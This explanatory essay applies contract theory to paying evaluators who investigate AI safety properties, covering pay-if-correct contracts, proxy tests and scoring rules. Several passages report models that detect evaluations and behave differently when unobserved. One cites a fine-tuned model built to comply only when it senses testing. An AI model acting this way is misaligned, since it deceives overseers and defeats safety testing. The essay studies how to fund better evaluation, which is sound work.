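# How to pay an evaluator to investigate an AI safety property that no contract can specify

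## The hiring problem: what is bought, what can be paid for and what stays hidden

An AI safety evaluation is an investigation that ends in a report on whether an AI system is safe. Suppose a regulator pays a firm to find out whether a language model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching. The firm's staff can spend months building scenarios realistic enough to fool the model and reading thousands of transcripts, or they can run a few standard benchmarks and write a confident forty-page report. The two reports may look alike to the regulator. Writing a contract that gets the firm to do the longer investigation is a problem in contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with paying people for work the payer cannot watch.

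Public bodies already buy work of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to appoint independent experts to do so. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* reported a budget of €9.08 million for one round of outside help, split into six lots, one of them on loss of control. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. Developers are becoming buyers too. In early December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

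Economists use the term "principal" for the party that hires and pays someone to do a job. Here the principal may be a regulator, a buyer, a fund or the developer, meaning the company whose AI system is under investigation. The evaluator is the person, firm or AI model paid to investigate and report. The principal wants to learn the system's safety state, which in the simplest case is either "safe" or "unsafe". The principal and the evaluator both initially assign probability q to "unsafe".

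For the unwatched-model question, q is well away from both zero and one. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated robot control, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of being tested, and in 39% of the others. *SayDo* nonetheless reports that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. The earlier findings collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) are just as mixed. Steering a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differ from model to model, so somebody has to examine the particular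 system.

### The order of events

The parties act in a fixed sequence, and much depends on it.

1. The system has a safety state, which neither party can see.
2. The principal offers a contract and commits to it.
3. The evaluator accepts, then either investigates at a cost c or skips the work. The principal cannot tell which.
4. The evaluator reports "safe" or "unsafe".
5. The result of a proxy test arrives.
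6. The principal pays whatever the contract prescribes for that combination of report and result.

This is essentially the timing in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025), the closest general model of the problem. The evaluator has to report before the test result arrives, because otherwise they could copy the result and skip the work.

A proxy test is a noisy measurement related to the safety state, and payment can depend on its result. In the example, the regulator might run disguised scenarios after receiving the firm's report, following a protocol both sides agreed to at signing, and flag the model if it misbehaves in more than a stated share of them. The test's hit rate h is the chance that it flags an unsafe system, and its false alarm rate f is the chance that it flags a safe one. A test with h = 0.7 and f = 0.1 misses three unsafe systems in ten and wrongly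 flags one safe system in ten. If h equals f, the result carries no information about the safety state, so no contract based on it can buy an investigation.

The cost c can be large. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, used $400,000 in tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. The bill is an imperfect guide to c because OpenAI paid for the credits. A principal can reimburse metered computing against receipts. The difficult part of c is whatever leaves no receipt, such as the time an analyst spends wondering why one transcript looks odd.

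### Why safety cannot go into the contract

A contract cannot pay the evaluator for being right, because the safety state is uncontractible. No court or agreed procedure can establish it in time for payment to depend on it.

Part of the difficulty is describing the property in a contract. A clause requiring that the model "behaves the same when unobserved" would need a list of the ways in which a model can be unobserved, and nobody has that list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the wider point that benchmarks sample particular tasks and conditions, and may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine behaviour elsewhere. Showing that a system can do something is also weak evidence of when it will. Simpler contracts have gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver a hundred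 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They list several causes of such gaps, including that people fail to foresee circumstances, choose not to spend the effort of drafting for them, or leave out terms that would cost too much to enforce. Some facts are left out of contracts because no enforcer could verify them.

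Delay makes the hiring problem worse. Xia's example is a consultant who forecasts the long-term profitability of a new product and wants to be paid before the profits appear, which will take years. The profits do eventually appear in the accounts, but a model's disposition to misbehave when unobserved might surface in three years or never, because the developer retires the model first or because the model misbehaves only where nobody looks. Even if an incident comes to light, the parties can still argue about its cause. The developer will blame a careless user or an update made after the evaluation, and a judge would have no settled way to decide.

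This differs from the textbook case, in which the worker's effort is hidden but the outcome is well defined. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine will run before it breaks down. The owner cannot observe the effort, but the owner, the repairman and a judge can all measure the running time, so the owner can base pay on it. An outcome can be well defined even if it lies far in the future. Two parties can agree today on what would count as a bridge still standing in ten years. The safety state has no such agreed measure, so the proxy test has to be used instead.

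Some safety questions are narrow enough to specify in a contract. For example, a contract can define a test of whether a model answers any of 500 listed prompts with a working recipe for a listed poison, and a laboratory can determine the answer. The principal can then base payment directly on that answer. The hiring problem arises when the property that matters extends beyond the list, as it does for most questions that worry regulators.

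### What a flat fee buys

The firm bears the cost of the investigation, but the regulator gets the benefit and cannot see whether the firm investigated. This is called moral hazard. Two standard assumptions about the evaluator keep the analysis simple. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) builds the basic model on them.

The evaluator is assumed to be risk neutral, which means it cares only about the expected amount of money and not about its spread. A risk-neutral firm values an even chance of $200,000 or nothing as much as a certain $100,000. The evaluator is also assumed to have limited liability, which means no payment to it can be negative, so the harshest possible penalty for a bad evaluator is to be paid nothing.

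Limited liability matters more than it seems to. Holmstrom leaves risk-neutral agents out of the analysis because moral hazard can be avoided with them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the principal can sell the whole project to the agent for a lump sum, which gives the agent full incentive to work hard because the agent keeps all the returns. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator would be to pay a large deposit at signing and earn it back by being right. A small nonprofit does not have that much money, and limited liability rules out the arrangement.

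The consequence is rent, which is expected pay above the cost of the investigation. Write W for what the evaluator expects to receive after investigating, and G for the most that an evaluator can expect by skipping the work and guessing. The evaluator investigates only if

W − c ≥ G.

The left-hand side is the evaluator's rent. G cannot be negative, because the principal cannot fine the evaluator for a bad guess, and it is normally positive, because guesses are sometimes right. The principal must therefore leave the evaluator at least as much rent as the evaluator could collect by guessing.

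With a flat fee, the regulator pays w whatever happens, so W and G both equal w and the condition becomes w − c ≥ w, which no fee can satisfy if the work costs anything. Doubling the fee may attract a more capable firm to the tender, but after signing, that firm still saves c by not investigating. A bonus that depends only on the report also fails, because if "unsafe" earns more than "safe", an evaluator who cares only about money will write "unsafe" without investigating.

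Evaluators care about more than pay, so not everyone on a fixed fee shirks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human mover, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the path, the robot knocks it over, but the human walks around it, expecting to pay for the breakage, lose the job or a good name, or feel guilty. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, and many have convictions. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI risk among its main concerns. Some official schemes rely on such motives more or less openly. The EU rules for its scientific panel of AI experts, published on EUR-Lex, call for "adequate remuneration" under the Commission's ordinary provisions and for independence from AI providers.

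The model leaves all this out, though Xia notes that one could extend it to an expert with a personal stake in the answer. It makes sense to study money alone first because the other motives can fail. Reputation disciplines people whose mistakes come to light, but a safety state may become known late or never. This protects a careless evaluator's reputation, and it is also why a contract can't depend on the state. Conviction can fail too, or it can bias the report towards the answer the evaluator expected.

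### Paying for knowledge

Unlike a repairman, whose extra effort makes a machine run longer, an evaluator who works harder produces a better-informed opinion about a system without making it safer. *Delegation of Investment Decisions* makes the same distinction between the standard agent, whose task is to raise the chance that an agreed project succeeds, and the expert, who helps to choose which project to undertake, if any.

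The distinction changes which payments have any effect. Suppose the regulator offers a bonus whenever the proxy test flags the model, thinking that this will encourage the firm to hunt for problems. The chance of a flag is

qh + (1 − q)f.

With q = 0.2, h = 0.7 and f = 0.1, this comes to 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. The figure is the same whether the firm investigates for six months or does nothing, because investigating changes neither the model nor the test. The bonus therefore doesn't reward investigation. Xia similarly says that a payment tied only to the state gives the agent no incentive, because the agent does not control the state. In the repairman's case, by contrast, a payment tied only to the outcome provides the whole incentive.

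The investigation changes the evaluator's forecast of the test result. An evaluator that has done no work can say only that the test will flag the model with probability 0.22. If it investigates, it raises that probability to 0.7 when it finds the model unsafe and lowers it to 0.1 when it finds the model safe. The forecast changes less if the investigation can itself err. A contract can reward the investigation only through this change in the forecast, so it must tie pay to the report and the test result jointly. The simplest way to do so is the pay-if-correct contract, which pays only when the two agree.

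Treating q as fixed is a simplification, because an investigation that finds a fault may lead the developer to repair it, and a developer who expects a thorough investigation may build more carefully. Both effects are good reasons to want evaluators, but they do not help the principal to pay one, since the contract concerns the safety state of the system as the firm received it.

The forecasts above rest on a further assumption: once the safety state is given, the evaluator and the test err independently. In symbols,

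P(report, result | state) = P(report | state) × P(result | state).

If the system is unsafe, the evaluator's failure to spot the danger does not change the probability that the test will miss it too. In Xia's terms, the agent can learn about the test result only indirectly, by learning about the state. This is likely to hold when the principal and agent do not know each other's sources of information.

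The assumption is a strong one for AI evaluation. A model that recognises the firm's scenarios as tests may well recognise the regulator's too and behave well in both, causing both evaluations to err for the same reason. Ordinary procurement can also undermine independence. The EU AI Office's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, asks contractors to develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This keeps the tools from developers, but a contractor who built one knows it well. If the Commission then used the tool to check the same contractor's reports, the contractor could forecast the tool's result without learning much about safety.

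### Where the theory comes from

Holmstrom's 1979 paper is a founding work on hidden action. Its best-known result is that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off when the contract uses it. This gives a reason to expect that even a noisy test can help. In the paper's numerical example, where the repairman dislikes risk, he works half as hard under the best available contract as he would if the owner could watch him. The version of the problem with a risk-neutral agent and no negative payments goes back to David Sappington in 1983, according to *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020).

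Demski and Sappington (1987), in *Delegated Expertise*, turned from workers to experts. They assume that the principal cannot readily monitor either the effort an expert puts into becoming informed or the information that results. *Buying Opinions* (2022) names them among the pioneers of a literature in which a principal hires an agent to collect information that bears on the principal's payoff. Many of the later models let pay depend on the true state once it becomes known. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), by contrast, excludes money, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine a setting in which either party could prove how much effort went into learning. The principal in that model therefore influences the expert mainly by choosing whom to ask. Xia's model lies between these two approaches, because nobody can prove the effort or establish the state, but a test is available.

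Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied incomplete contracting to AI by treating the AI system as the agent and its reward function as the contract. They call the designer's failure to specify everything that matters "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In the hiring problem, the system is usually what the evaluator examines, although the evaluator may also be an AI model. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute still treats what a principal can and cannot contract on with an AI agent as an open research question.

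Xia's theorems concern experts of any kind, and applying them to AI safety is an extrapolation. The mathematics carries over unchanged, but Xia's model assumes that both parties know q, c, h and f, and that assumption is harder to meet in AI safety. A company that launches products every year can compare early sales with eventual profits across its past launches to estimate how good a signal early sales are. Estimating h for a test of whether an AI model misbehaves when unwatched requires a supply of models already known to do so, and few exist outside the laboratories that build them on purpose.

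## Setting the payments when the system is either safe or unsafe

In a pay-if-correct contract, the principal chooses two payments. The evaluator receives tS for reporting "safe" if the proxy test does not flag the system, and tU for reporting "unsafe" if the test does flag it. Otherwise, the evaluator receives nothing. Suppose for now that an investigation always reveals the safety state. The principal wants the smallest payments at which an evaluator would rather spend c on investigating than guess.

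### The cheapest contract

An evaluator who investigates and reports honestly can expect

W = (1 − q)(1 − f)tS + qh·tU.

An evaluator who skips the work can report "safe" every time or "unsafe" every time. Choosing between the two by coin toss earns the average of their expected payments, so it never beats the better one.

Compare honest work with always writing "safe". On a safe system, both evaluators submit the same report and earn the same. They differ only on an unsafe system, where the honest evaluator earns tU if the test flags it and the guesser earns tS if the test misses it. Investigating is therefore worth its cost only if

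q[h·tU − (1 − h)tS] ≥ c.

Always writing "unsafe" is the mirror image. The two evaluators now differ only on a safe system, where the honest one earns tS if there is no flag and the guesser earns tU if there is a false alarm:

(1 − q)[(1 − f)tS − f·tU] ≥ c.

To solve these, divide the upper inequality by q and the lower one by 1 − q. Multiplying the upper one by f and the lower one by h, then adding them, makes tU cancel. Multiplying by 1 − f and 1 − h instead makes tS cancel. With h greater than f, this gives the smallest possible payments:

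tS = [hc/(1 − q) + fc/q] / (h − f)

tU = [(1 − f)c/q + (1 − h)c/(1 − q)] / (h − f).

A pay-if-correct contract can't get the evaluator to investigate if either payment is lower than this. These two amounts satisfy both conditions, so they give the cheapest such contract that does. At exactly these payments, the evaluator is indifferent between investigating and guessing. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent evaluator investigates, but a real principal would pay slightly more.

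The principal does not have to pay extra for honesty. Both brackets must be positive, so an evaluator who has found the system unsafe earns more by reporting "unsafe" than "safe", and one who has found it safe earns more by reporting "safe". Xia proves more generally that once the payments give the right incentive to learn, truthful reporting costs the principal nothing extra.

### A worked example

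This example uses q = 0.1, h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, so its test is noisier than the one in the earlier example. Money is in units of $10,000, and c = 10. The figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a published study.

Here c/q is 100 and c/(1 − q) is 11.1, so

tS = (0.7 × 11.1 + 0.3 × 100) / 0.4 = 94.4

tU = (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 11.1) / 0.4 = 183.3.

An honest evaluator collects tS with probability 0.63 and tU with probability 0.07, so the expected pay is 72.3. The work costs 10, which leaves a rent of 62.3. This rent equals what the evaluator could expect to earn by guessing. The test leaves a system unflagged 66% of the time, so always writing "safe" earns 0.66 × 94.4 = 62.3 on average, and always writing "unsafe" earns the same amount (0.34 × 183.3). The principal has to pay an honest evaluator 10 more than guessing earns to cover the cost of the work.

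A perfect test would cut the bill but would not remove the rent. With h = 1 and f = 0, the payments fall to tS = 11.1 and tU = 100, and expected pay falls to 20. The evaluator still keeps a rent of 10, because somebody who always writes "safe" is right nine times in ten. With a perfect test the rent equals c whatever the value of q. In general, writing F for the overall chance of a flag, the rent is

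cF(1 − F) / [q(1 − q)(h − f)],

which grows without limit as the test becomes uninformative.

Paying the same amount t for either correct report is more expensive in this example. The payment has to satisfy 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3)t ≥ 10, so the smallest t that works is 250, which raises expected pay to 175. Most of that money rewards correct reports of "safe", which a guesser would usually get right. The cheapest contract pays nearly twice as much for a confirmed "unsafe" as for a confirmed "safe" because "unsafe" is much harder to get right by luck.

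### Paying for disagreement and paying for verdicts

An honest evaluator in the example goes unpaid 30% of the time because the test is noisy. If the principal instead paid 20 when the evaluator reports "safe" and the test flags the system, guessing "safe" would pay more, so the principal would also have to raise tU by 20 to restore the balance. Together, the two changes would add 20 to the payment whenever the test flags the system, whatever the report. Like the bonus for flags in the previous section, this would raise the expected payment by 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 without inducing any extra work.

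The same argument rules out any payment when the report and the test disagree. In any contract that works, "unsafe" must earn more than "safe" after a flag and less after no flag. For each test result, the principal can therefore subtract the lower amount from both without changing the evaluator's incentives. Xia extends this to many states and many test results. If enough repetitions of the test would reveal how likely each state is, then for each test result, the cheapest contract pays nothing for at least one report.

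A fee for a particular verdict does more damage. Suppose a regulator wants to encourage the evaluator to look for problems and adds 20 for every "unsafe" report, whatever the test result. Always reporting "unsafe" now earns 82.3, while honest investigation earns 64.3 after its cost, since only one system in ten is unsafe. Even an evaluator who had investigated would lie about a safe system, because reporting "unsafe" would earn an expected 75 and reporting "safe" only 66.1.

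With a fee of 20 for every "safe" report, the evaluator also earns more by always writing "safe" (82.3) than by investigating honestly (80.3). The margin is smaller here because an honest evaluator still collects the fee nine times in ten. A developer offers such a fee when it gives repeat business to evaluators that clear its systems, though few principals would write one into a contract.

### Removing the rent

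Suppose limited liability did not apply and the principal could subtract 62.3 from every payment. The evaluator would then pay 62.3 whenever its report disagreed with the test. The differences between the payments would stay the same, so the evaluator would have the same incentive to investigate. Guessing would earn nothing on average, and honest work would earn just enough to cover its cost.

| Report and test result | Probability after honest work | Pay with limited liability | Pay with 62.3 at stake |
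|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", no flag | 0.63 | 94.4 | 32.1 |
| "Unsafe", flag | 0.07 | 183.3 | 121.0 |
| Report and test disagree | 0.30 | 0 | −62.3 |
| Expected pay | | 72.3 | 10.0 |

Xia proves in general that, without limited liability, the principal can buy any investigation the test can support and pay only what it costs the evaluator.

The obvious way to arrange this is with a bond, the deposit mentioned earlier, which the evaluator forfeits if the report and the test disagree. To remove the whole rent, the evaluator must be able to lose at least 62.3 on top of the 10 it has already spent on the work. The principal could deduct different amounts after flagged and unflagged results, but the deductions must average 62.3, so at least one of them must be that large. A smaller bond reduces the rent one for one, so an evaluator that can stake 20 keeps a rent of 42.3.

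When the test is this noisy, an evaluator who has done everything right still forfeits the bond three times in ten. A large firm with many contracts can average out these losses, but a nonprofit with two contracts a year might not survive them. The principal also profits from every forfeited bond, which is a reason to have someone else run the test. Even without a bond, the principal saves money whenever the test disagrees with the evaluator's report. Xia leaves for future work the question of what happens when the principal might misreport the test result.

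Deferred pay and clawback do less than a bond. Under clawback, the principal pays on delivery and recovers the money if the test later contradicts the evaluator's finding. If the principal can recover only what it paid under that contract, the evaluator ends up with zero, as it already would under the pay-if-correct contract. Clawback reduces the rent only if the principal can also recover money from the evaluator's other assets, and a legal claim on a firm without assets is worth little. Deferral has the same limit within a single job, but it can do more over several jobs because the principal can hold back earnings from early contracts as a bond for later ones. The evaluator then has something to lose, although it must trust the principal to release the money eventually.

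Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, show how limited liability changes the idea of selling the project to the agent. In their example, an investor hires a financial adviser to choose between a risky asset, which will be worth 10 if prices rise and 0 if they fall, and a safe asset, which is worth 5 either way. The investor could sell the adviser the proceeds, or a fraction α of them, for a fixed fee. But if the adviser then picks the risky asset and prices fall, the adviser loses the fee, which limited liability forbids.

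Clark and Reggiani replace the fee with a transfer that depends on whether prices rose or fell, which the adviser does not control. The investor sets the transfer so that the adviser's lowest possible payment in each case is zero. In the example, the investor takes back 5α after a rise and nothing after a fall. This turns the adviser's share of profits into a pay-if-correct contract, which pays 5α for choosing the risky asset before a rise or the safe one before a fall, and nothing for a wrong choice.

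Clark and Reggiani prove that every Pareto optimal contract, meaning one where neither party can gain without the other losing, consists of a share of output, a transfer of this kind and a "distortion". The distortion appears when the investor wants to leave the adviser less than the share and transfer alone would. Since the investor cannot reduce a payment below zero, it changes other payments instead, and the best changes depend on whether learning about one state makes it easier to learn about another. Clark and Reggiani assume that a contract can depend on the true state and on the output of the decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model has neither, so it cannot copy their contract directly, but their analysis shows why the payment table should contain those zeros.

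The same difficulty arises in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), where a principal pays an agent whose noisy experiment may lead to a launch. The principal cannot charge the agent for harmful launches, so giving the agent a share of the value does not deter wasteful experiments.

### Investigations that fail or mislead

Real investigations do not always reveal whether the system is safe. Suppose an evaluator who investigates sees signs of danger with probability a if the system is unsafe (the hit rate) and with probability b if it is safe (the false alarm rate). If these errors are independent of the test's errors given the system's state, the two earlier conditions require dividing both payments by a − b.

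With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, tS rises from 94.4 to 134.9 and tU from 183.3 to 261.9. The rent rises to 89.0 and expected pay to 99.0, even though the principal learns less.

The principal also has to read a report of "unsafe" differently, as "considerably more worrying than we thought" rather than "probably unsafe". In this version of the example, an evaluator who has seen signs of danger believes that the system is unsafe with probability 0.47, yet its expected payment is 128 for reporting "unsafe" and 69 for reporting "safe". A regulator would want to hear about a rise from 0.1 to 0.47, so this is not a flaw in the contract.

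If an investigation reveals the state with probability s and otherwise reveals nothing, the principal has to divide both payments by s. With even prior odds and a perfect test, each payment becomes 2c/s, which matches the minimum budget for a single task in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022).

An evaluator whose work has failed is in the same position as one who never tried, and under the basic contract it will submit a guess. The principal would rather know that the report is a guess. One remedy is to permit a third report, "inconclusive", that earns a flat payment equal to the expected payment from a guess. For s = 0.5 in the example, that is 124.7. This doesn't raise the principal's expected cost, because the evaluator would have earned the same on average by guessing. But a lazy evaluator can also claim the flat payment, without any risk.

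### Bets, forecasts and scoring rules

The contract can also be viewed as a choice between two bets. One bet pays 183.3 if the test flags the system, and the other pays 94.4 if it does not. An evaluator who has not investigated values each bet at 62.3. An evaluator who has investigated knows which bet is better and reveals the finding by choosing it.

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they state and what then happens. It is "proper" if the forecaster does best by stating their true belief. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, show that any menu of contracts is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, because the agent's choice from the menu reveals what they believe. They then find the menu that buys a given piece of information at the lowest expected payment when no payment can be negative. It contains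 one bet for each possible outcome. Each bet pays only if its outcome occurs, and its prize is inversely proportional to the outcome's probability before anyone investigated.

Their theorem concerns an outcome that both parties eventually observe. In the hiring problem that outcome is the test result. The prizes are then α/0.66 and α/0.34, where

α = c / (M − 1)

and M is the average, over the evaluator's possible findings, of the largest ratio between an outcome's new probability and its old one. In the example, M is 0.9 × 0.7/0.66 + 0.1 × 0.7/0.34 = 1.1604. That makes α equal to 62.3, the rent, and the prizes come out at 94.4 and 183.3 as before.

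The formula is useful in practice because the ratio between the two payments depends only on how often the test flags systems of this kind. A regulator can estimate that from past test results without knowing whether any of those systems was unsafe. Quantities that are harder to estimate, such as the quality of the investigation, affect only the overall scale of the payments. The result extends to tests with more than two outcomes, where the evaluator chooses among more bets. Papireddygari and Waggoner also cover agents who act on what they have learned, such as an evaluator who repairs faults, and give an efficient algorithm for that case.

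A different construction shows how much of the rent comes from noise. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes a rule that pays a true report one divided by the prior probability of the reported state. Multiplied by c, this is the perfect-test contract, which pays 100 for "unsafe" and 11.1 for "safe". The paper then gives a formula for scoring reports against a noisy signal with known error rates instead of the true state. The formula adjusts the payments so that the forecaster's expected score stays the same in every state. In the example, the evaluator receives 175 for "unsafe" and 19.4 for "safe" when the test agrees, and loses 75 for "unsafe" and 8.3 for "safe" when it disagrees.

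Expected pay under these terms is 20, the same as with a perfect test, so noise alone costs a risk-neutral principal nothing if it can impose fines. To remove the fines, the principal has to add 75 to both payments that follow an unflagged result and 8.3 to both that follow a flag. This raises expected pay by 52.3 and gives the contract in the table. The evaluator's rent is 62.3, of which 10 would remain with a perfect test. The other 52.3 arises because the test is noisy and the evaluator cannot pay fines.

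Familiar scoring rules can require much higher pay. The quadratic rule, which forecasters often use, pays K[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the stated probability of a flag and x is 1 if the flag comes and 0 if it does not. In the example, K must be 694 to cover an investigation cost of 10, which makes expected pay about 549, more than seven times the minimum. Pay is this high because the rule rewards any sensible forecast generously, including the forecast of 0.34 that an evaluator can make without investigating.

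*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It caps payments and looks for the proper scoring rule that gives the largest reward for becoming informed. Under the best rule, expected pay is V-shaped. It is lowest for somebody who still holds the prior belief and rises in a straight line as the belief moves in either direction. The pay-if-correct contract also has this shape. With a cap of 183.3, that contract can motivate an investigation costing 10, while the quadratic rule can motivate one costing only 2.6. The paper proves that the quadratic rule can fall short of the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

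The same paper is also useful when an evaluator must check many properties of one system. Li and colleagues began with students marking each other's work against a list of criteria. Suppose a student who makes an effort has a one-in-n chance of learning the right mark on each of n criteria. If the teacher averages the student's scores across all the criteria, the reward for effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the student may choose, after reading the work, which single criterion to be scored on, the reward does not shrink in this way. A regulator with twenty safety questions and a limited budget could likewise let the evaluator choose which finding to be paid on.

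The payments so far assume an evaluator who is indifferent to risk, but the contract makes its pay uncertain. Suppose instead that the evaluator values an even chance of 100 or nothing the same as a certain 38, and that its attitude to risk does not change with its wealth. Under the contract in the table, without a bond, always writing "safe" is worth 51.6 to this evaluator and investigating is worth 48.7 after its cost, so it writes "safe" without investigating. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) finds the best scoring rules with capped payments for evaluators of this type. With two outcomes, the optimal rule can still take a simple form, in which all forecasts above the prior share one pair of payments and all forecasts below it share another. Only the sizes of the payments change, and they depend on the prior and the degree of risk aversion,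 which the principal has to know.

Risk aversion also weakens the case for bonds. Liu and Saona cite a result from *Buying Opinions* that a principal must pay a risk-averse agent more than the information costs to acquire, because any incentive to learn also exposes the agent to risk.

### Linear programs and harder jobs

Finding the cheapest contract is a linear program, meaning that the expected payment is a weighted sum of the individual payments and each condition sets a limit on such a sum. Computers solve these problems quickly even with hundreds of possible reports and test results. Dütting and colleagues set out the general version for hidden work, along with its "dual", a companion program that shows how much the minimum expected payment would rise if each condition were made slightly stricter.

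In the example, suppose that always writing "safe" without looking cost the evaluator 1 more on average, perhaps because careless reports sometimes came to light. The principal's expected payment would then fall by 5.95. The same increase for always writing "unsafe" would reduce it by only 1.28. A principal with limited means of catching lazy work should therefore focus on checking reports of "safe".

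Dütting and colleagues also warn that optimal contracts rely on exact knowledge of the inputs and are sensitive to small errors. The example has this weakness because both conditions hold with no margin. An evaluator that privately believes q is 0.05 will not investigate, because a one-in-twenty chance of gaining 100 by discovering that the system is unsafe is worth only 5, and the work costs 10. An evaluator that believes q is 0.2 will always write "unsafe".

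The principal can guard against this by paying more. A contract that works for every q between 0.05 and 0.2 has tS = 171.9 and tU = 359.4. If q is 0.1, expected pay is 133.4, nearly twice the original figure. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies which rule has the best worst case when the principal is uncertain about what the agent might learn. Li and colleagues report that the quadratic rule is the best worst-case choice across a large family of settings, so a principal who knows very little may have good reason to use it despite its cost.

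Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, let the evaluator choose among several levels of effort, each with its own cost and chance of finding the truth, and let the principal decide how much effort to pay for. They prove that if the true state eventually becomes observable, some optimal contract pays only for a correct report. The principal can then find an optimal contract by solving one linear program for each combination of an effort level and a default guess. In the worked example, a principal who would gain less than 72.3 from learning the safety state should pay for no effort and rely on its prior belief, even though the investigation itself costs only 10.

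Shao and Fang's second model is closer to the hiring problem, because the principal never sees the state, only a noisy number, such as the value of a portfolio, that depends on both the state and the report the principal acted on. They propose paying a fixed prize if the number falls within a narrow window around the value that a correct report would produce on average. For a suitable class of noise, the gap between this contract and the best one that secures honest reports shrinks in proportion to one over the largest permitted prize. The approach therefore works best with large prizes that the evaluator seldom wins, which would suit few evaluators who are not risk-neutral.

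In the noisy case, the cheapest contract that gets the evaluator to investigate may not get it to report honestly. Shao and Fang construct an example with four states, in which mistaking one particular state for another does the principal no harm. Securing both effort and honesty costs at least 1.67 in expectation, while a contract that tolerates that mistake costs 1.59, so the principal does better to accept the false report. They prove that this cannot happen when every false report harms the principal enough and the noise is small enough relative to that harm. For a regulator choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", false reports may well be harmful enough, but whether the noise is small enough depends on the test.

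## Which safety questions a given test cannot pay for

When a system is either safe or unsafe, a regulator can use any test with h greater than f to buy an investigation at some price. With three states this is no longer true. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model misbehaves when it believes that nobody is watching. There are at least three possibilities: the model is safe, it is openly unsafe and misbehaves even when observed, or it is covertly unsafe and misbehaves only when unobserved. With some tests, no payment will get an evaluator to find out whether the model is safe or covertly unsafe.

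### Two identical rows

Suppose the proxy test flags 10% of safe models and 80% of openly unsafe ones. A covertly unsafe model detects the test and behaves like a safe one, so the test also flags 10% of covertly unsafe models.

| State | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Openly unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Covertly unsafe | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Xia treats a table like this as a matrix, with a row for each state and a column for each result. A contract sets a payment for each combination of report and result. A report's average payment in a given state is the sum of its payments, each multiplied by the probability of that result in the state's row. If the report "covertly unsafe" pays 500 after no flag and 40 after a flag, it earns an average of 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 40 = 454 when the model is covertly unsafe, and also 454 when the model is safe. These averages match whatever the payments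 are, because the two rows are identical. The evaluator therefore has no financial reason to spend money finding out whether the model is safe or covertly unsafe.

Bonds and fines, which removed the rent in the two-state case, do not help here, because the totals also match when some payments are negative. Papireddygari and Waggoner give the general result that no payment can induce costly learning if nothing the evaluator could learn would change its forecast of the contractible outcome.

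An evaluator that happens to know the answer can still report it, and loses nothing by doing so if "safe" and "covertly unsafe" carry the same payments. A regulator who can't reward an evaluator for telling the two apart should at least pay the same for both reports, so that the evaluator has no financial reason to go against its conscience or risk its reputation.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can condition its behaviour on signs of an evaluation, then two models with different dispositions can produce the same distribution of observations under any given finite behavioural test. Passing the test therefore shows only that a model behaves well under the test's conditions, which a covertly unsafe model can also do. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to comply perfectly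 when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. The demonstration does not show how common such models are.

### Which investigations a contract can induce

Each report gives the evaluator a list of expected payments, one for each state. The column space of a test is the set of all lists the principal can create by choosing any payments, including fines. For the test above, the column space consists of every list of the form (a, b, a).

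The evaluator so far has either investigated or not. Xia's theorems cover an evaluator who can also choose what to look into and how thoroughly. In the main version of the model, every belief the evaluator might end up with has a price, and an investigation costs the average price of the beliefs it leads to. Prices change smoothly with beliefs, and the marginal cost of ruling a state out completely is infinite. Write gk for the marginal cost at the belief behind report k. This is a list with one entry per state, showing how fast the price changes as that state's probability changes. Xia's Theorem 1 is that a contract can induce a given investigation if and only if its cost is finite and, for every pair of reports k and j,

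gk − gj lies in the column space of the test.

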